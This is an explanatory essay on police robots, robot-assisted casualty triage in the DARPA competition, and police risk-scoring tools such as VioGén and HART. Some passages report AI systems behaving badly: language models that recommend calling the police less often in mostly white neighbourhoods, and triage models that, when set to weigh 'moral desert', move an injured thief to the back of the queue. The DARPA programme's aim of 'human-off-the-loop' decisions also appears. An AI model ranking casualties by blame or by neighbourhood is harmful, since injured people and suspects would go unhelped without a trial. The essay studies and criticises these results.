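The inspector general found no racial bias in Omnilert's software, reasoning that it looks at moving objects and does not consider race or gender. That doesn't rule out bias, because software that ignores race can still make more mistakes about one group, for example if its cameras show dark skin poorly at dusk. Testing for this requires counting the false alarms for each group and comparing them with the number of people from that group whom the cameras recorded. Bias can also affect how people respond to an alert. The student's grandfather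 asks whether the principal would have called the police about white boys.

General models can pick up bias from the setting instead of the person. *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* reports that some models, when shown home-security videos, recommended calling the police less often in mostly white neighbourhoods, other things being equal. The skin tone of the people in the videos had no clear effect. Those models are out of date, but the method is still useful, and the result shows that a test which varied only the suspect's face could miss the bias. Engineers can check for bias by running the same model on thousands of altered scenes before anyone gets hurt, which they can't do with an officer.

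### Does safety make police gentler?

Mistakes also depend on how much danger the decision-maker is in and how much time they have. Supporters of police robots argue that someone who is not in danger will feel less fear, take more time and choose a milder weapon. There is some laboratory evidence on the effect of time. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* explains that when players of the shooting game have 630 milliseconds to respond, their racial bias appears mainly as wrong shots at unarmed black men. When they have 850 milliseconds, it tends to appear as slower reactions. An operator behind a screen can often take much more than the extra 220 milliseconds.

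The evidence on fear is weaker. *Cardiac afferent activity modulates the expression of racial stereotypes* reports that, among 30 players, racial bias in errors varied with the phase of the heartbeat in which the picture appeared. The result suggests that the state of the body can influence such decisions, and a machine has no heartbeat to affect its decisions in this way. But the players were safe in a laboratory, so the result is weak evidence about officers who fear for their lives.

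In the most commonly cited real example, a drone operator in Chula Vista saw that a man's reported gun was a lighter. The operator had time to look and nothing to fear, and may well have prevented a shooting. But this is a single success, and judging the practice also requires knowing how often operators there mistook a harmless object for a gun or missed a real one. The officers might also have recognised the lighter themselves when they arrived. Most importantly, a person recognised it, so the case supports sending a camera ahead of armed officers but not letting the machine decide.

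Critics expect people to use force more readily from a distance. The classic evidence comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter ordered people to give what they believed were electric shocks to a stranger. About 65 per cent continued to the highest voltage when the stranger was in another room, compared with 30 per cent when they had to press his hand onto the shock plate. The effect is large, but Milgram's participants were obeying an experimenter in the same room and had no threat to assess. A drone operator also sees the person on screen, sometimes in more detail than an officer behind a car door would.

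Military drone crews are closer to police operators, and they don't seem to treat killing as a video game. Otto and Webber (2013) found that American Air Force drone pilots had mental health diagnoses about as often as pilots of crewed aircraft, after adjusting for differences such as age and previous deployments. But an operator can suffer after an attack without having been reluctant to carry it out, so the finding doesn't refute the critics.

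Critics also worry that responsibility becomes diffuse when many people share a decision. For example, the Kenwood alert went to 15 people, 10 of them in the county police, and the students' lawyer asks why none of those 10 told the officers on their way that the object was a packet of crisps. Each may have assumed that somebody else had. According to the suit, the officers also had the picture with them and didn't look at it before drawing their guns. A robot operation with a pilot, an analyst, a supervisor and a vendor could fail in the same way.

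### What happened when police got Tasers

Tasers are the closest thing to a historical test of the claim that police use less force when they have milder weapons. Police leaders introduced them partly in the hope that officers would shoot fewer people. In 2010 Chicago began issuing Tasers to ordinary patrol officers, and Ba and Grogger (2018) studied the effect in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force*. Officers used Tasers much more often and got hurt less often. The number of injured civilians did not change, and the study found no evidence that officers fired their guns less.

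A trial with the City of London Police was better designed, because shifts were randomly assigned to include an officer with a Taser or not. *The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"* (Ariel, Lawes and colleagues, 2019) reports that police used force 48 per cent more often on the Taser shifts. They hardly ever fired the Tasers, so most of the extra force was of other kinds, such as restraint. One explanation is that the sight of a weapon makes people more aggressive, and officers then respond to the aggression.

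These studies bear on robots only indirectly. In both cities the officers facing suspects could still get hurt, so the studies tested the effect of adding a weapon, not of removing the danger to officers. City of London officers also do not usually carry guns, unlike most American officers. Still, the results give reason to doubt the claim that a robot with a Taser would replace shootings. It might be used mostly on people whom nobody would have shot. And if the sight of a holstered Taser can provoke someone, a robot that drives up with one already pointed at him may provoke him more.

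### Robots against a pretend school shooter

One experiment tests robots that intervene against an attacker without a human controlling them. In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, McClurg (2025) put 150 men, with an average age of 23.5, into a virtual copy of Columbine High School, the site of a 1999 massacre. Each wore a headset and had five minutes to shoot as many simulated students and teachers as possible. Two robots, one on each floor, tried to get in the way.

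The robots had no weapons. An "aggressive" robot predicted where the shooter would be in five seconds and raced there, while a "passive" one followed five metres behind him. They distracted him just by being there, with a siren and flashing lights, or with a siren, lights and puffs of smoke. Each condition had 30 men.

| Robot | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| None | 35.2 |
| Aggressive, no added distraction | 32.1 |
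| Aggressive, lights and siren | 29.2 |
| Passive, lights, siren and smoke | 24.8 |
| Aggressive, lights, siren and smoke | 18.8 |

The most active robot cut the number of victims by 46.6 per cent. Smoke seems to account for most of the reduction. Adding it to an aggressive robot with lights and a siren prevented about ten shootings per game, whereas the difference between passive and aggressive robots that both used smoke was small enough to be due to chance.

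The simulation made the robots' task easier than it would be in a real shooting. They received the shooter's position from the school's cameras, so the experiment did not test whether a robot can pick out the attacker, which the school drone pilots in Texas would also have to do. Their sensors and motors worked perfectly. The simulated students followed a script, and McClurg acknowledges that smoke might slow down real students trying to escape. A real attacker could also learn to ignore the robot or destroy it. The figures for the group without a robot came from an earlier study, which makes the comparison weaker than if all five groups had taken part together. The players were volunteers pretending to be shooters, although earlier work had found that such players resemble real school shooters in how often they fire and how many people they hit.

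Even so, the result weakens the assumption, often made by both supporters and critics, that a robot has to hurt the attacker to be useful. Obstructing him may save many lives, and a mistake would be far less serious. If a robot mistook a student for the gunman, smoke in his face would harm him, but much less than being shot.

### An experiment that would settle it

A fair comparison would put officers and machines through the same encounters. Actors could play several hundred scenes based on real police calls, with replica weapons and simulated shots. Most of the people portrayed would be harmless, as in life, and some would be deaf, confused, or holding a torch or a toy gun. The organisers would randomly assign each scene to an officer who is physically present, an officer operating a robot, a robot that needs an officer's approval, or a robot acting alone. They would count how many harmless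 people each arrangement hurt and how many dangerous people it failed to stop. They would also record how severe the force was, how long each decision took, and whether the errors affected one group more than others.

The comparison must include a group of officers operating robots by remote control. Without that group, a good result for the autonomous robot might only show that decisions improve when no officer is in danger, which police could achieve with remote control.

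The trial would have to be large because the worst errors are rare. If a robot hurts nobody wrongly in 300 scenes with harmless people, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, because zero errors in n attempts is statistically compatible with a rate of up to about 3/n. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 such scenes without an error. Actors and officers could not get through that many in a day. Software could if the scenes were recorded, but a recording can't react to what the robot does.

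Tests with actors can't show whether police would send armed robots to calls that an officer would have settled by talking. To find out, a police force would have to randomly choose which eligible calls get a remote-controlled robot, as the London trial did with Tasers, and count all the force used at every call. The software could run during the same calls and record what it would have done, without being able to act.

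## How would a robot decide which casualties to help first?

Medics sort casualties by short written procedures, so triage looks easier to automate than decisions about using force. Robots can now make many of the measurements these procedures need. At a competition in November 2026, medics helped by robots found about twice as many casualties as medics working alone. But the procedures leave some choices open, such as whether a wounded attacker should wait until his victims have been treated, and a robot that ranks casualties would have to be told how to make those choices too.

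### Four questions, four casualties

The best-known American procedure is START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), which a hospital and a fire department in Newport Beach, California, devised in the early 1980s. A responder spends less than a minute on each adult, works through four questions in order, and stops as soon as an answer determines the casualty's category.

1. Can the casualty walk? If so, the category is green (minor).
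2. Is the casualty breathing? If not, the responder opens the airway. Someone who still doesn't breathe is black (dead or beyond help). Someone who then starts breathing, or who takes more than 30 breaths a minute, is red (immediate).
3. Is blood circulating? Someone with no pulse at the wrist is red.
4. Can the casualty obey a simple command, such as "squeeze my hand"? Someone who can't is red, and someone who can is yellow (delayed).

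Suppose a man has stabbed three people in a shopping arcade and a police officer has shot him.

| Casualty | Walks? | Breathing | Wrist pulse | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager with a cut arm | Yes | Not checked | Not checked | Green |
| Shopkeeper bleeding from the thigh | No | 24 a minute | None | Red |
| Attacker with a bullet in the chest | No | 36 a minute | Not checked | Red |
| Older man with a neck wound | No | None, even with his airway open | Not checked | Black |

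The shopkeeper and the attacker tie for first, followed by the teenager and then the older man. If the shopkeeper had a wrist pulse, the medic would ask her to squeeze a hand and would classify her as yellow if she could.

START gives the shopkeeper and the attacker the same priority, so a lone medic has to choose between them, and the procedure contains no question about who caused the injuries. It also fixes the point at which medics give up on someone, although the right point depends on how many medics there are. With four ambulance crews in the arcade, one would probably try to resuscitate the older man.

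START is also an imperfect standard for a robot to copy. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, states in *Transforming Combat Casualty Care* that today's triage methods can't reliably predict who needs life-saving care first. A robot that followed START perfectly would therefore make the same mistakes as a medic who did.

### Measuring people from two metres away

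A University of Maryland team called RoboScout has built drones and robot dogs to assess a casualty's ability to move, severe bleeding, breathing difficulty and alertness, a list close to START's. A drone can detect who gets up and walks. A 3D camera on the robot dog records chest movement to assess breathing.

The pulse is harder to measure without touching someone. Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026) explains that each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin. The robot dog extends an arm and points a high-resolution camera at the forehead and cheeks. Software then separates the colour changes by frequency and looks for the pulse among them. A strong signal at 1.5 cycles a second, for example, means 90 beats a minute.

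The precision of the result depends on how long the camera records. With T seconds of video, a basic frequency analysis can only separate rates that differ by at least about 60/T a minute, which is 6 a minute after ten seconds and 2 a minute after thirty. The same limit applies to breathing, so after ten seconds the software might not distinguish 28 breaths a minute from 33, which fall on opposite sides of START's cut-off. More sophisticated methods can separate closer rates if the signal is clean, but injured people move about, which makes it noisy.

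WTOP News' *Can AI turn a robot dog into a first responder?* (2025) describes a robot dog that approaches a casualty and tests their alertness by saying it is there to help and asking what happened. It talks using a language model similar to ChatGPT. If the robot judges the injuries critical, it shouts "Medic, medic!" Software that the team calls an inference engine combines evidence from several sensors and robots, and medics see the casualties as coloured pins on a map.

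Some of START's steps require touch, however. A man whose tongue is blocking his throat can look the same to a camera as a man who has died, because neither chest moves. A medic tells them apart by opening the airway, which these robots can't do. If a robot labelled both men black, it would leave without help someone a medic could save just by opening his airway. It would be safer for the robot to report that it detects no breathing and leave the black label to a person.

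Heart rate is also a poor substitute for a wrist pulse, which START uses as a rough sign of blood pressure. The shopkeeper's heart may be racing because she has lost a lot of blood, but a frightened bystander's heart races too.

The camera method may also be least accurate for some of the casualties who most need help. Heavy blood loss leaves less blood in the skin, which weakens the colour changes the camera measures. Dark skin also weakens the signal because it absorbs more light, so developers should report errors separately by skin tone.

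Clothes hide injuries from cameras. *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous, Send in* (Tucker, 2026) describes a RoboScout trial with a staged 13-vehicle pile-up. The robots had ten minutes to survey the scene before two medics went in. One medic ran to a talking manikin with a severed arm, cut off its clothes to apply a tourniquet, and found a second wound in the thigh that was pumping out fake blood.

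Robots are also weak at handling unusual cases. In the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage*, an engineer on the team warns that robots will miss anything their training data did not include, whereas people are good at recognising such cases.

### The DARPA Triage Challenge

DARPA ran a three-year competition to improve these systems, and 14 teams were due to compete in the final round in Texas from 5 to 13 November 2026. Other teams had similar designs. The University of Pennsylvania's *Autonomous Search-and-Triage Robots for the DARPA Triage Challenge*, for instance, describes drones that find casualties and ground robots that measure their vital signs. British researchers have pursued a related idea in ATRACT (A Trustworthy Robotic Autonomous system to support Casualty Triage), a project meant to help military medics.

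The teams first had to pass four tests without human control: find the casualties, identify the severely injured within five minutes, assess injuries in detail, and measure vital signs. The best teams then worked alongside medics in simulated disasters. DARPA's *systems competition* describes the scoring for this stage.

| Weight | What earns points |
|---|---|
| 25% | Machines locate casualties quickly and accurately before they die |
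| 25% | Machines classify them quickly and accurately before they die |
| 20% | Medics treat severely injured casualties before they die |
| 15% | The team ranks casualties correctly for evacuation |
| 15% | The team picks the right people for the first evacuation vehicles |

Teams earned another 15 points if their machines ran autonomously at least 60 per cent of the time. If the weighted score has a maximum of 100, like the scores in the first stage, this bonus was worth as much as a perfect evacuation ranking. A police force that copied this scoring would reward suppliers for removing people from the process, whether or not that helped anyone.

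The first-stage score for detailed assessment was the share of correct answers, so a machine that put a dying woman last for evacuation would lose no more points than one that sent a man with a sprained ankle first. This is reasonable for comparing teams, but a hospital or a police force would want to penalise putting the dying woman last much more heavily.

*UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage* (Herschbach, 2026) reports that RoboScout won the DARPA Triage Challenge, receiving $1.5 million and a further $12,500 for measuring vital signs accurately. The runner-up, DART, had won the two earlier rounds using only drones. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (TecnoAndroid) reports that DART's drones were very fast but could assess each casualty only once, while RoboScout's machines kept returning to people after the medics arrived. Repeated assessment matters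 because a casualty's triage category can change from yellow (delayed) to red (immediate) within ten minutes.

About 500 volunteers played casualties, with artificial injuries and warmed fake blood. RoboScout and its medics found every casualty, while two medics working without robots found about half. In the final, the team stopped treatment five minutes before the end to review its priorities and found three cases of internal bleeding.

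The results are impressive, but most of the measured gain came from finding people, and the comparison does not show how much the machine's ranking added. To measure that, DARPA would have to give some medics a map with plain pins and others the same map with pins coloured by urgency. RoboScout's operators also took manual control for nearly 40 per cent of each run, just below the limit for the autonomy bonus, and the medics made the final decisions about whom to treat.

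The vital-signs test was artificial too. Actors can't fake an abnormal pulse, so DARPA brought in athletes, some pedalling exercise bikes and others with a resting pulse of around 40. None of them had lost blood. Jeremy Pamplin, the doctor who manages the programme, says developers still need to check the models on real patients.

### Giving a machine a medic's priorities

In the Moment, a separate DARPA programme announced in 2022, deals with the choices that START leaves open. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) quotes the programme's aim of building algorithms that can take "human-off-the-loop" responsibility where trusted experts disagree and no right answer exists, which would mean delegating those decisions entirely.

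The researchers begin with "decision-maker attributes", the tendencies that lead competent medics to make different choices from one another. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) used six: following protocol, fairness, avoiding risk, continuing to treat a current patient, moral desert (favouring people who behaved well) and utilitarianism (seeking the best total outcome). Cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios in which each option reflected a high or low level of an attribute.

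Researchers profile a medic using personality tests and short scenarios that force a choice. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, estimate that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 of these choices. That is too many to ask of each person, so they use fewer and smooth the answers into a probability distribution. They then compare the medic's distribution with the AI's using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which, with base-2 logarithms, is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

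Two decision-makers can have a small divergence and still often disagree about whom to treat first. If a medic treats the victim before the attacker in 80 per cent of scenarios and an AI does so in 50 per cent, the divergence is only about 0.07, but they will disagree in half of all cases if they choose independently.

Hu and colleagues aligned language models to an attribute, such as fairness, without retraining them. They gave the model a definition of the attribute and a description of how someone high or low in it behaves. They then asked for five answers under the "high" instructions and five under the "low" ones. If the target is high fairness, each option's score is its "high" votes minus its "low" votes. Option A, with four "high" votes and one "low" vote, would score 3, while option B, with one "high" vote and four "low" votes, would score −3, so the system would choose A.

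Without instructions about attributes, Llama 2 13B, the best model tested, matched the target about half the time, no better than a model that ignored the target. With instructions and voting, it matched 83 per cent of "high" targets and 86 per cent of "low" ones. These scores measure how often the model followed a setting, not whether patients would live.

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario similar to the arcade case, in which a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him. By default, the model treated the thief first because his injuries were worse. When instructed to give moral desert high weight, it treated the other person first, on the ground that he had more "moral merit".

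The settings are not fully reliable, either. Ravichandran and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B matched its moral-desert target in two thirds of cases. Kaleido-XXL, a model built to weigh values, had the best average across the six attributes, about 83 per cent, but scored only 50 per cent on fairness. Newer models may well follow such instructions better, but a police force that told its robot to ignore blame would still have to test whether it did.

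### Do medics trust a machine that agrees with them?

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested whether American military medical staff put more trust in an AI that shares their priorities. They measured each person's attributes, showed them decisions by AI systems set to match or clash with their priorities, and asked how much they trusted each decision-maker. Among the 64 participants, closer alignment went with higher trust, but the correlation was weak, at a little over 0.2. When made to choose, participants preferred an aligned AI to an unadjusted one 85 per cent of the time.

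The 85 per cent figure measures which of two machines the medics preferred, not how willing they were to give up the decision. At the outset, DARPA (2022) planned a stricter test in which triage professionals would choose between an aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm and a human without knowing which was which.

People without medical training reacted similarly. Smith and colleagues gave 263 civilians simulated triage cases and found that the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the AI made the same choice as the participant. Explanations made no statistically clear difference.

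Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran related trials in October 2025. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* reports that medics reviewed decisions they thought another medic had made, and learned only afterwards that an AI had made them. One attribute in the trials was "merit focus", which Dstl illustrates by asking whether a medic would treat an injured attacker or a victim first. Hiding the AI is a good way to isolate the effect of shared priorities, but it doesn't show whether medics would delegate the same decision to a system they knew was a machine.

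Trust is a doubtful goal here because medics will prefer a machine that shares their view on whether attackers should wait, and that preference doesn't show which order is right. The casualties have no say in whose priorities the machine copies, and their chances could depend on which medic's profile someone had loaded.

The law also excludes some priorities that the researchers measure. The trials in both countries include "affiliation focus", a preference for casualties from one's own unit or a similar military background. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which medics treat wounded soldiers, including enemies. Knowing that medics have this bias is useful, but it doesn't justify building the bias into a machine.

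### Four principles and one medic

Suppose the only medic in the arcade has time to treat the shopkeeper or the attacker, but not both, before the ambulances arrive. Their chances of survival are as follows.

| Whom the medic treats | Shopkeeper survives | Attacker survives | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | 90% | 0% | 0.9 |
| Attacker | 30% | 40% | 0.7 |

A robot that aims to save the most lives would treat the shopkeeper. If it helps the worst-off person first, it would treat the attacker, because without help the attacker will certainly die, while the shopkeeper has a 30 per cent chance of surviving. Tossing a coin would give them equal chances of treatment and save 0.8 lives on average. Ranking by blame would also put the shopkeeper first. A robot that ignores blame could still use any of the other three principles.

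The case for saving the most lives is that everyone counts equally and more people survive. Cohn and colleagues give the example of a medic who treats several moderately injured people instead of one who is severely wounded. But the principle can repeatedly sacrifice people who are hard to save, such as the old and the frail, and it relies on survival estimates that may be wrong. Helping the worst off first protects those people, but a medic with only twenty minutes may use them on someone who dies anyway. A lottery is a fair way to break a real tie, and a machine can run one without favouritism, but it seems careless when one person needs help far more than another.

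Some attributes introduce bias indirectly. Cohn and colleagues also describe a "quality of life" attribute, which favors people likely to recover good function. A robot using it would tend to help disabled people later, even if nobody had given it a rule about disability.

A serious argument for considering blame is that the attacker created the shortage of medics, and it seems unfair that his victim should die because of it. But a medic at the scene doesn't know who is guilty. The man on the floor may be a shopper who grabbed the knife, or someone in a psychotic episode whom a court would not hold responsible. Ranking him last can also amount to a death sentence without a trial. The UN's *Basic Principles* require police to get medical help to anyone injured, with no exception for suspects.

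A robot might consider blame when choosing whom to treat, without anyone noticing. In the table, a robot that saves the most lives and a robot that punishes attackers both choose the shopkeeper. To tell them apart, testers can swap the injuries, so that the attacker has the thigh wound and the shopkeeper has the bullet in the chest. A robot that ignores blame will now treat the attacker first, because he gains more from treatment. Many people would find that hard to watch, which is a good reason to decide on the principle in public beforehand. The same test can show whether a robot considers a casualty's age, sex or race.

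### When the robot is also armed

The police robot in the car park case carried both a Taser and a first-aid kit, but using force and giving first aid can require opposite interpretations of the same behaviour. Suppose a robot orders a man on the ground to show his hands and he does nothing. Under START, failing to obey a command is a sign that he needs help immediately, but threat-detection software may classify it as resistance. If he presses a hand to a wound under his jacket, a triage system should flag a possible injury, while a weapon detector may classify the movement as reaching for a gun.

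The robot's errors can also compound. A robot that mistakes a bystander for the attacker may use force on him and then, if it takes blame into account, rank him last for treatment. Ranking casualties by medical need alone would limit the damage, because it doesn't depend on knowing who he is.

Danger can still justify delaying treatment. Medics shouldn't kneel beside a man who has a loaded pistol within reach, and McVay and colleagues measure how heavily people weigh their own safety in such cases. But danger, unlike blame, can end. Once an officer has removed the pistol, the man should return to the place in the queue that his injuries warrant. A system that stored a single label such as "hostile" could easily leave him at the bottom. An unarmed robot could shorten the delay by approaching him first to look for the pistol and measure his breathing while the medics stay under cover.

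Arming a triage robot may also make casualties harder to find. The robot needs people to call out, answer questions and walk towards it, but survivors of a shooting may hide from a machine that has just fired at someone. RoboScout's robot dogs could approach people because they were role players who knew they were safe.

Engineers could reduce these conflicts by keeping the triage and force software separate. The triage software would receive no information about who is a suspect, and the force software would have to treat an unresponsive person as a possible casualty. A human commander would decide when a dangerous casualty was safe to approach. Using separate robots would be better still, since survivors could learn that the triage robots never carry weapons. A police force that can afford only one robot would probably do more good by leaving it unarmed, because DARPA's competition showed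 that robots can help find wounded people, which doesn't require a weapon.

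## How do algorithms already rank people for police attention?

Robots that rank casualties are still being tested in competitions and trials, but police have used software to rank people for almost twenty years. Spain's VioGén grades the danger to victims of partner violence, and HART graded suspects in the English county of Durham. Neither is a robot, because they only turn answers and records into a score. But they provide the nearest evidence of what happens when police delegate decisions about whom to prioritise, because officers have used them on real people and some of the results are public.

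### VioGén and the women it rates

In January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack in their flat near Madrid. At the police station, an officer clicked through 35 yes-or-no questions, and the VioGén algorithm rated her risk as low. The police accepted the rating. Seven weeks later, her husband stabbed her to death. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that she had won a restraining order, which her husband largely ignored. When her brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help, he was told that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score".

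In 2007, Spain's Interior Ministry introduced VioGén, a system that rates a woman's risk of further violence from a partner or ex-partner, everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. Its questions include whether the man used a weapon, whether his violence has grown worse in the past six months, and whether the woman has told him she wants to leave. Some answers, such as signs that he is jealous or suicidal, count for more. Women at the lower risk levels mainly get follow-up calls. At the higher levels, police patrol near the woman's home and track the man, and at the top level they guard her around the clock.

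The formula uses conventional statistics. Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the current police protocol, states that the system does not learn from new cases and that its cut-off points stay fixed. The protocol also sets how soon officers must reassess each woman. El País' *Dos agresores reincidentes en los 13 asesinatos de 2026* (2026) gives the number of cases at each level in March 2026.

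| Level | Next reassessment due within | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 | 87,937 |
| Medium | 30 days | 14,566 |
| High | 7 days | 933 |
| Extreme | 72 hours | 25 |

### How often do officers change the score?

Officers may raise VioGén's rating if they know something the form leaves out, but they may not lower it. Spanish officials told the Times that police accept about 95 per cent of scores, and Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit, gives the same figure. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces that figure to a 2014 study, so the two sources may not be independent.

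Officers ought to accept a score that is usually right, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that they have stopped thinking. It would be more useful to know how often they accept wrong scores. The 95 per cent figure may also leave out some disagreement, because officers fill in the form themselves and can redo it before sending the file to the judge. An officer who distrusts a score could change an answer instead of overriding the score.

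Overruling the software does not always improve the rating, either. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville after her husband had punched and choked her. According to the Times, VioGén rated her risk as negligible. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) discusses a 2020 judgment against the Interior Ministry that appears to concern the same case. In that account, however, the software rated her risk as low, and officers reduced the rating to the lowest level without further enquiries. A judge then cited the rating and the husband's clean record in refusing her a restraining order, and about a month later her husband killed her.

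### What the killings show about the ratings

Partners or former partners killed 990 women between 2007 and the Times investigation, and 247 of those women had a VioGén score. The ministry would not release the scores, but the Times found 98 of them in judicial reports, and 55 of those were negligible or low risk.

This is less damning than it sounds, because about 83 per cent of active cases were at those two levels in 2024. If the scores had carried no information, those levels should have accounted for roughly 83 per cent of the killings, not 56 per cent. Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues calculate that between 2013 and 2015 the share of cases ending in a killing ranged from 0.01 per cent at the lowest level to 0.32 per cent at the highest level for which they give a figure. The ministry also credits VioGén with helping to cut repeat attacks from 40 to 15 per cent of cases, though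 other changes in Spain since 2007 may have contributed.

The ratings therefore help to sort cases, but killings are too rare to predict individually. VioGén has a second scale for lethal violence, which flags about 11,000 cases. In a typical year, about 16 women are killed by partners they had reported, and Martínez Garay and colleagues estimate that the scale would flag 13 of these cases. Locking up every flagged man would mean detaining about 846 men for each killing prevented. They conclude that the flag can justify extra police protection but not detention before trial, so whether a score is good enough depends on what police do with it.

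They also suspect that VioGén underprotects women born abroad, who are over-represented at the lowest risk levels. Among women who had gone to the police, those born abroad were about five times as likely per head to be killed. Some of this gap reflects the greater danger they face generally, since they were 3.6 times as likely overall to be killed by a partner. The ministry says these women get lower scores because they report fewer new attacks. But a woman may stop reporting attacks because she fears the police or deportation, and software that treats fewer reports as lower risk would then rate her too low.

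### What the 2025 revision changed

VioGén 2 abolished the lowest risk level, whose name meant that the police had detected no risk. The protocol acknowledges that some women with that rating had suffered serious attacks. Officers must now enter more information, draw up a safety plan with each victim and tell her what her rating is. In the Eticas audit, only 35 per cent of women knew their rating.

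The distribution of ratings has hardly changed. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the old system rated about 85 per cent of victims as being at little risk in November 2024, and 85 per cent of the cases in the table above are rated low. Removing a misleading label is sensible but doesn't by itself give anyone more protection.

Infobae's *La mitad de las víctimas de violencia de género en Madrid estaban* (2026) reports that partners or former partners killed eight women in the Madrid region in 2025, four of whom had low VioGén ratings. A regional minister said the algorithms "do not work", but four deaths among thousands of cases can't establish that. The region also complained of having one protection officer for every 100 women, a staffing shortage that no algorithm can fix.

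The ministry planned a deeper revision of the questions for 2026. El Periódico's *Violencia digital o agresiones a embarazadas* (2026) lists attempted strangulation among the new indicators. González Escarraman's husband had choked her ten years earlier. The article quotes one of VioGén's managers calling attempted strangulation the main sign of lethal danger in cases of physical violence.

### HART and the price of caution

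Durham's police and Geoffrey Barnes, a Cambridge criminologist, built the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to help decide which suspects to prosecute. They built it from about 104,000 custody records. HART consists of 509 decision trees, each a chain of simple tests on facts such as age, postcode and past offences. Each tree predicts whether a suspect will commit a serious offence within two years (high risk), only lesser offences (moderate) or none (low), and HART uses the most common prediction.

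HART's designers considered it worse to rate a future murderer low than to rate a harmless person high, so they tuned the model to make more of the second mistake to avoid the first. This has the same effect as lowering the decision threshold for a high rating. Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, tested the model on 14,882 custody cases from 2013. Urwin worked for the force, but the thesis reports the errors in detail. The table shows each combination of forecast and outcome as a share of all cases.

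| Forecast | Serious offence | Lesser offence | No offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6.3% | 10.0% | 2.2% |
| Moderate | 4.9% | 32.5% | 13.6% |
| Low | 0.7% | 5.8% | 24.0% |

The weighting worked as intended. Only 108 suspects with a low rating went on to commit a serious offence, about 2.4 per cent of the low ratings. In exchange, 332 suspects with a high rating committed no offence at all, and only a third of the high ratings were correct. But HART gave a high rating to only 53 per cent of the suspects who later committed serious offences. Most of the others had a moderate rating, so the 2.4 per cent figure leaves them out.

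ITPro's *Durham police look to AI for custody judgements* reported that HART's high-risk predictions were right 88 per cent of the time. That figure matches the share of high-rated suspects who committed any offence, however minor, although a high rating was supposed to predict a serious one.

A wrong high rating in VioGén mostly wastes police time, but in HART it could leave a suspect with a criminal record. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* explains that moderate-rated suspects could join a rehabilitation programme and avoid prosecution, while high-rated ones could not. Erring on the side of high ratings is therefore much harder to defend in Durham than in Spain.

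HART was barely more accurate than the custody officers it advised. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reports that in a later evaluation HART's forecasts were right 53.8 per cent of the time and the officers' 52.2 per cent. Fair Trials, which wants a ban on such tools, unfairly compares this to flipping a coin, even though there were three possible answers. Still, rating everybody moderate would have been right 48 per cent of the time in the 2013 data. The force says it stopped using HART in September 2020 because keeping it up to date and within legal and ethical rules took too many resources.

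In autumn 2016, Durham custody officers made their own forecasts for 888 suspects without seeing HART's. Their forecasts matched HART's in 56 per cent of cases, compared with about 45 per cent expected by chance. Officers agreed with only one in ten of HART's high ratings. They weren't overriding HART, and the tasks differ, but officers who form their own view first seem to disagree with software far more often than Spanish officers change VioGén scores, which happens in 5 per cent of cases.

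### Sorting emergency calls

Police also rank emergency calls, usually by a priority code that depends on what the caller says. The code can hide how serious a call is. Government Technology's *Drone Cops* quotes a sergeant in Chula Vista, California, who says that people may think "unknown problem" means nothing serious, when it can mean a caller who only screams.

The best trial evidence on software that listens to calls comes from ambulance services. In a Copenhagen trial published in 2021, Blomberg and colleagues tested a system that alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93 per cent of confirmed arrests with the alerts and about 91 per cent without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The task would be harder for a police version, because nobody can confirm that a man would have become violent if officers had not come, whereas doctors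 can confirm a cardiac arrest afterwards.

### Drones as first responders

In Chula Vista, a person decides where to send the police drones, robots that fly to emergency calls. An experienced officer listens to the calls as they come in and can launch a drone before a dispatcher has sent anyone. According to the Chula Vista Police Department (2026), the programme passed 25,000 missions in May 2026.

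In 2024, Government Technology found that drones reached the most serious calls in about 3.5 minutes and ground units in nearly 8, a wider gap than the 3.9 and 6.3 minutes reported in Western City. The department's own announcement gives an average of 97 seconds, but counts only missions in which the drone arrived before the officers. None of these figures comes from a controlled comparison. The operator chooses which calls get a drone and may favor those the drone can reach quickly.

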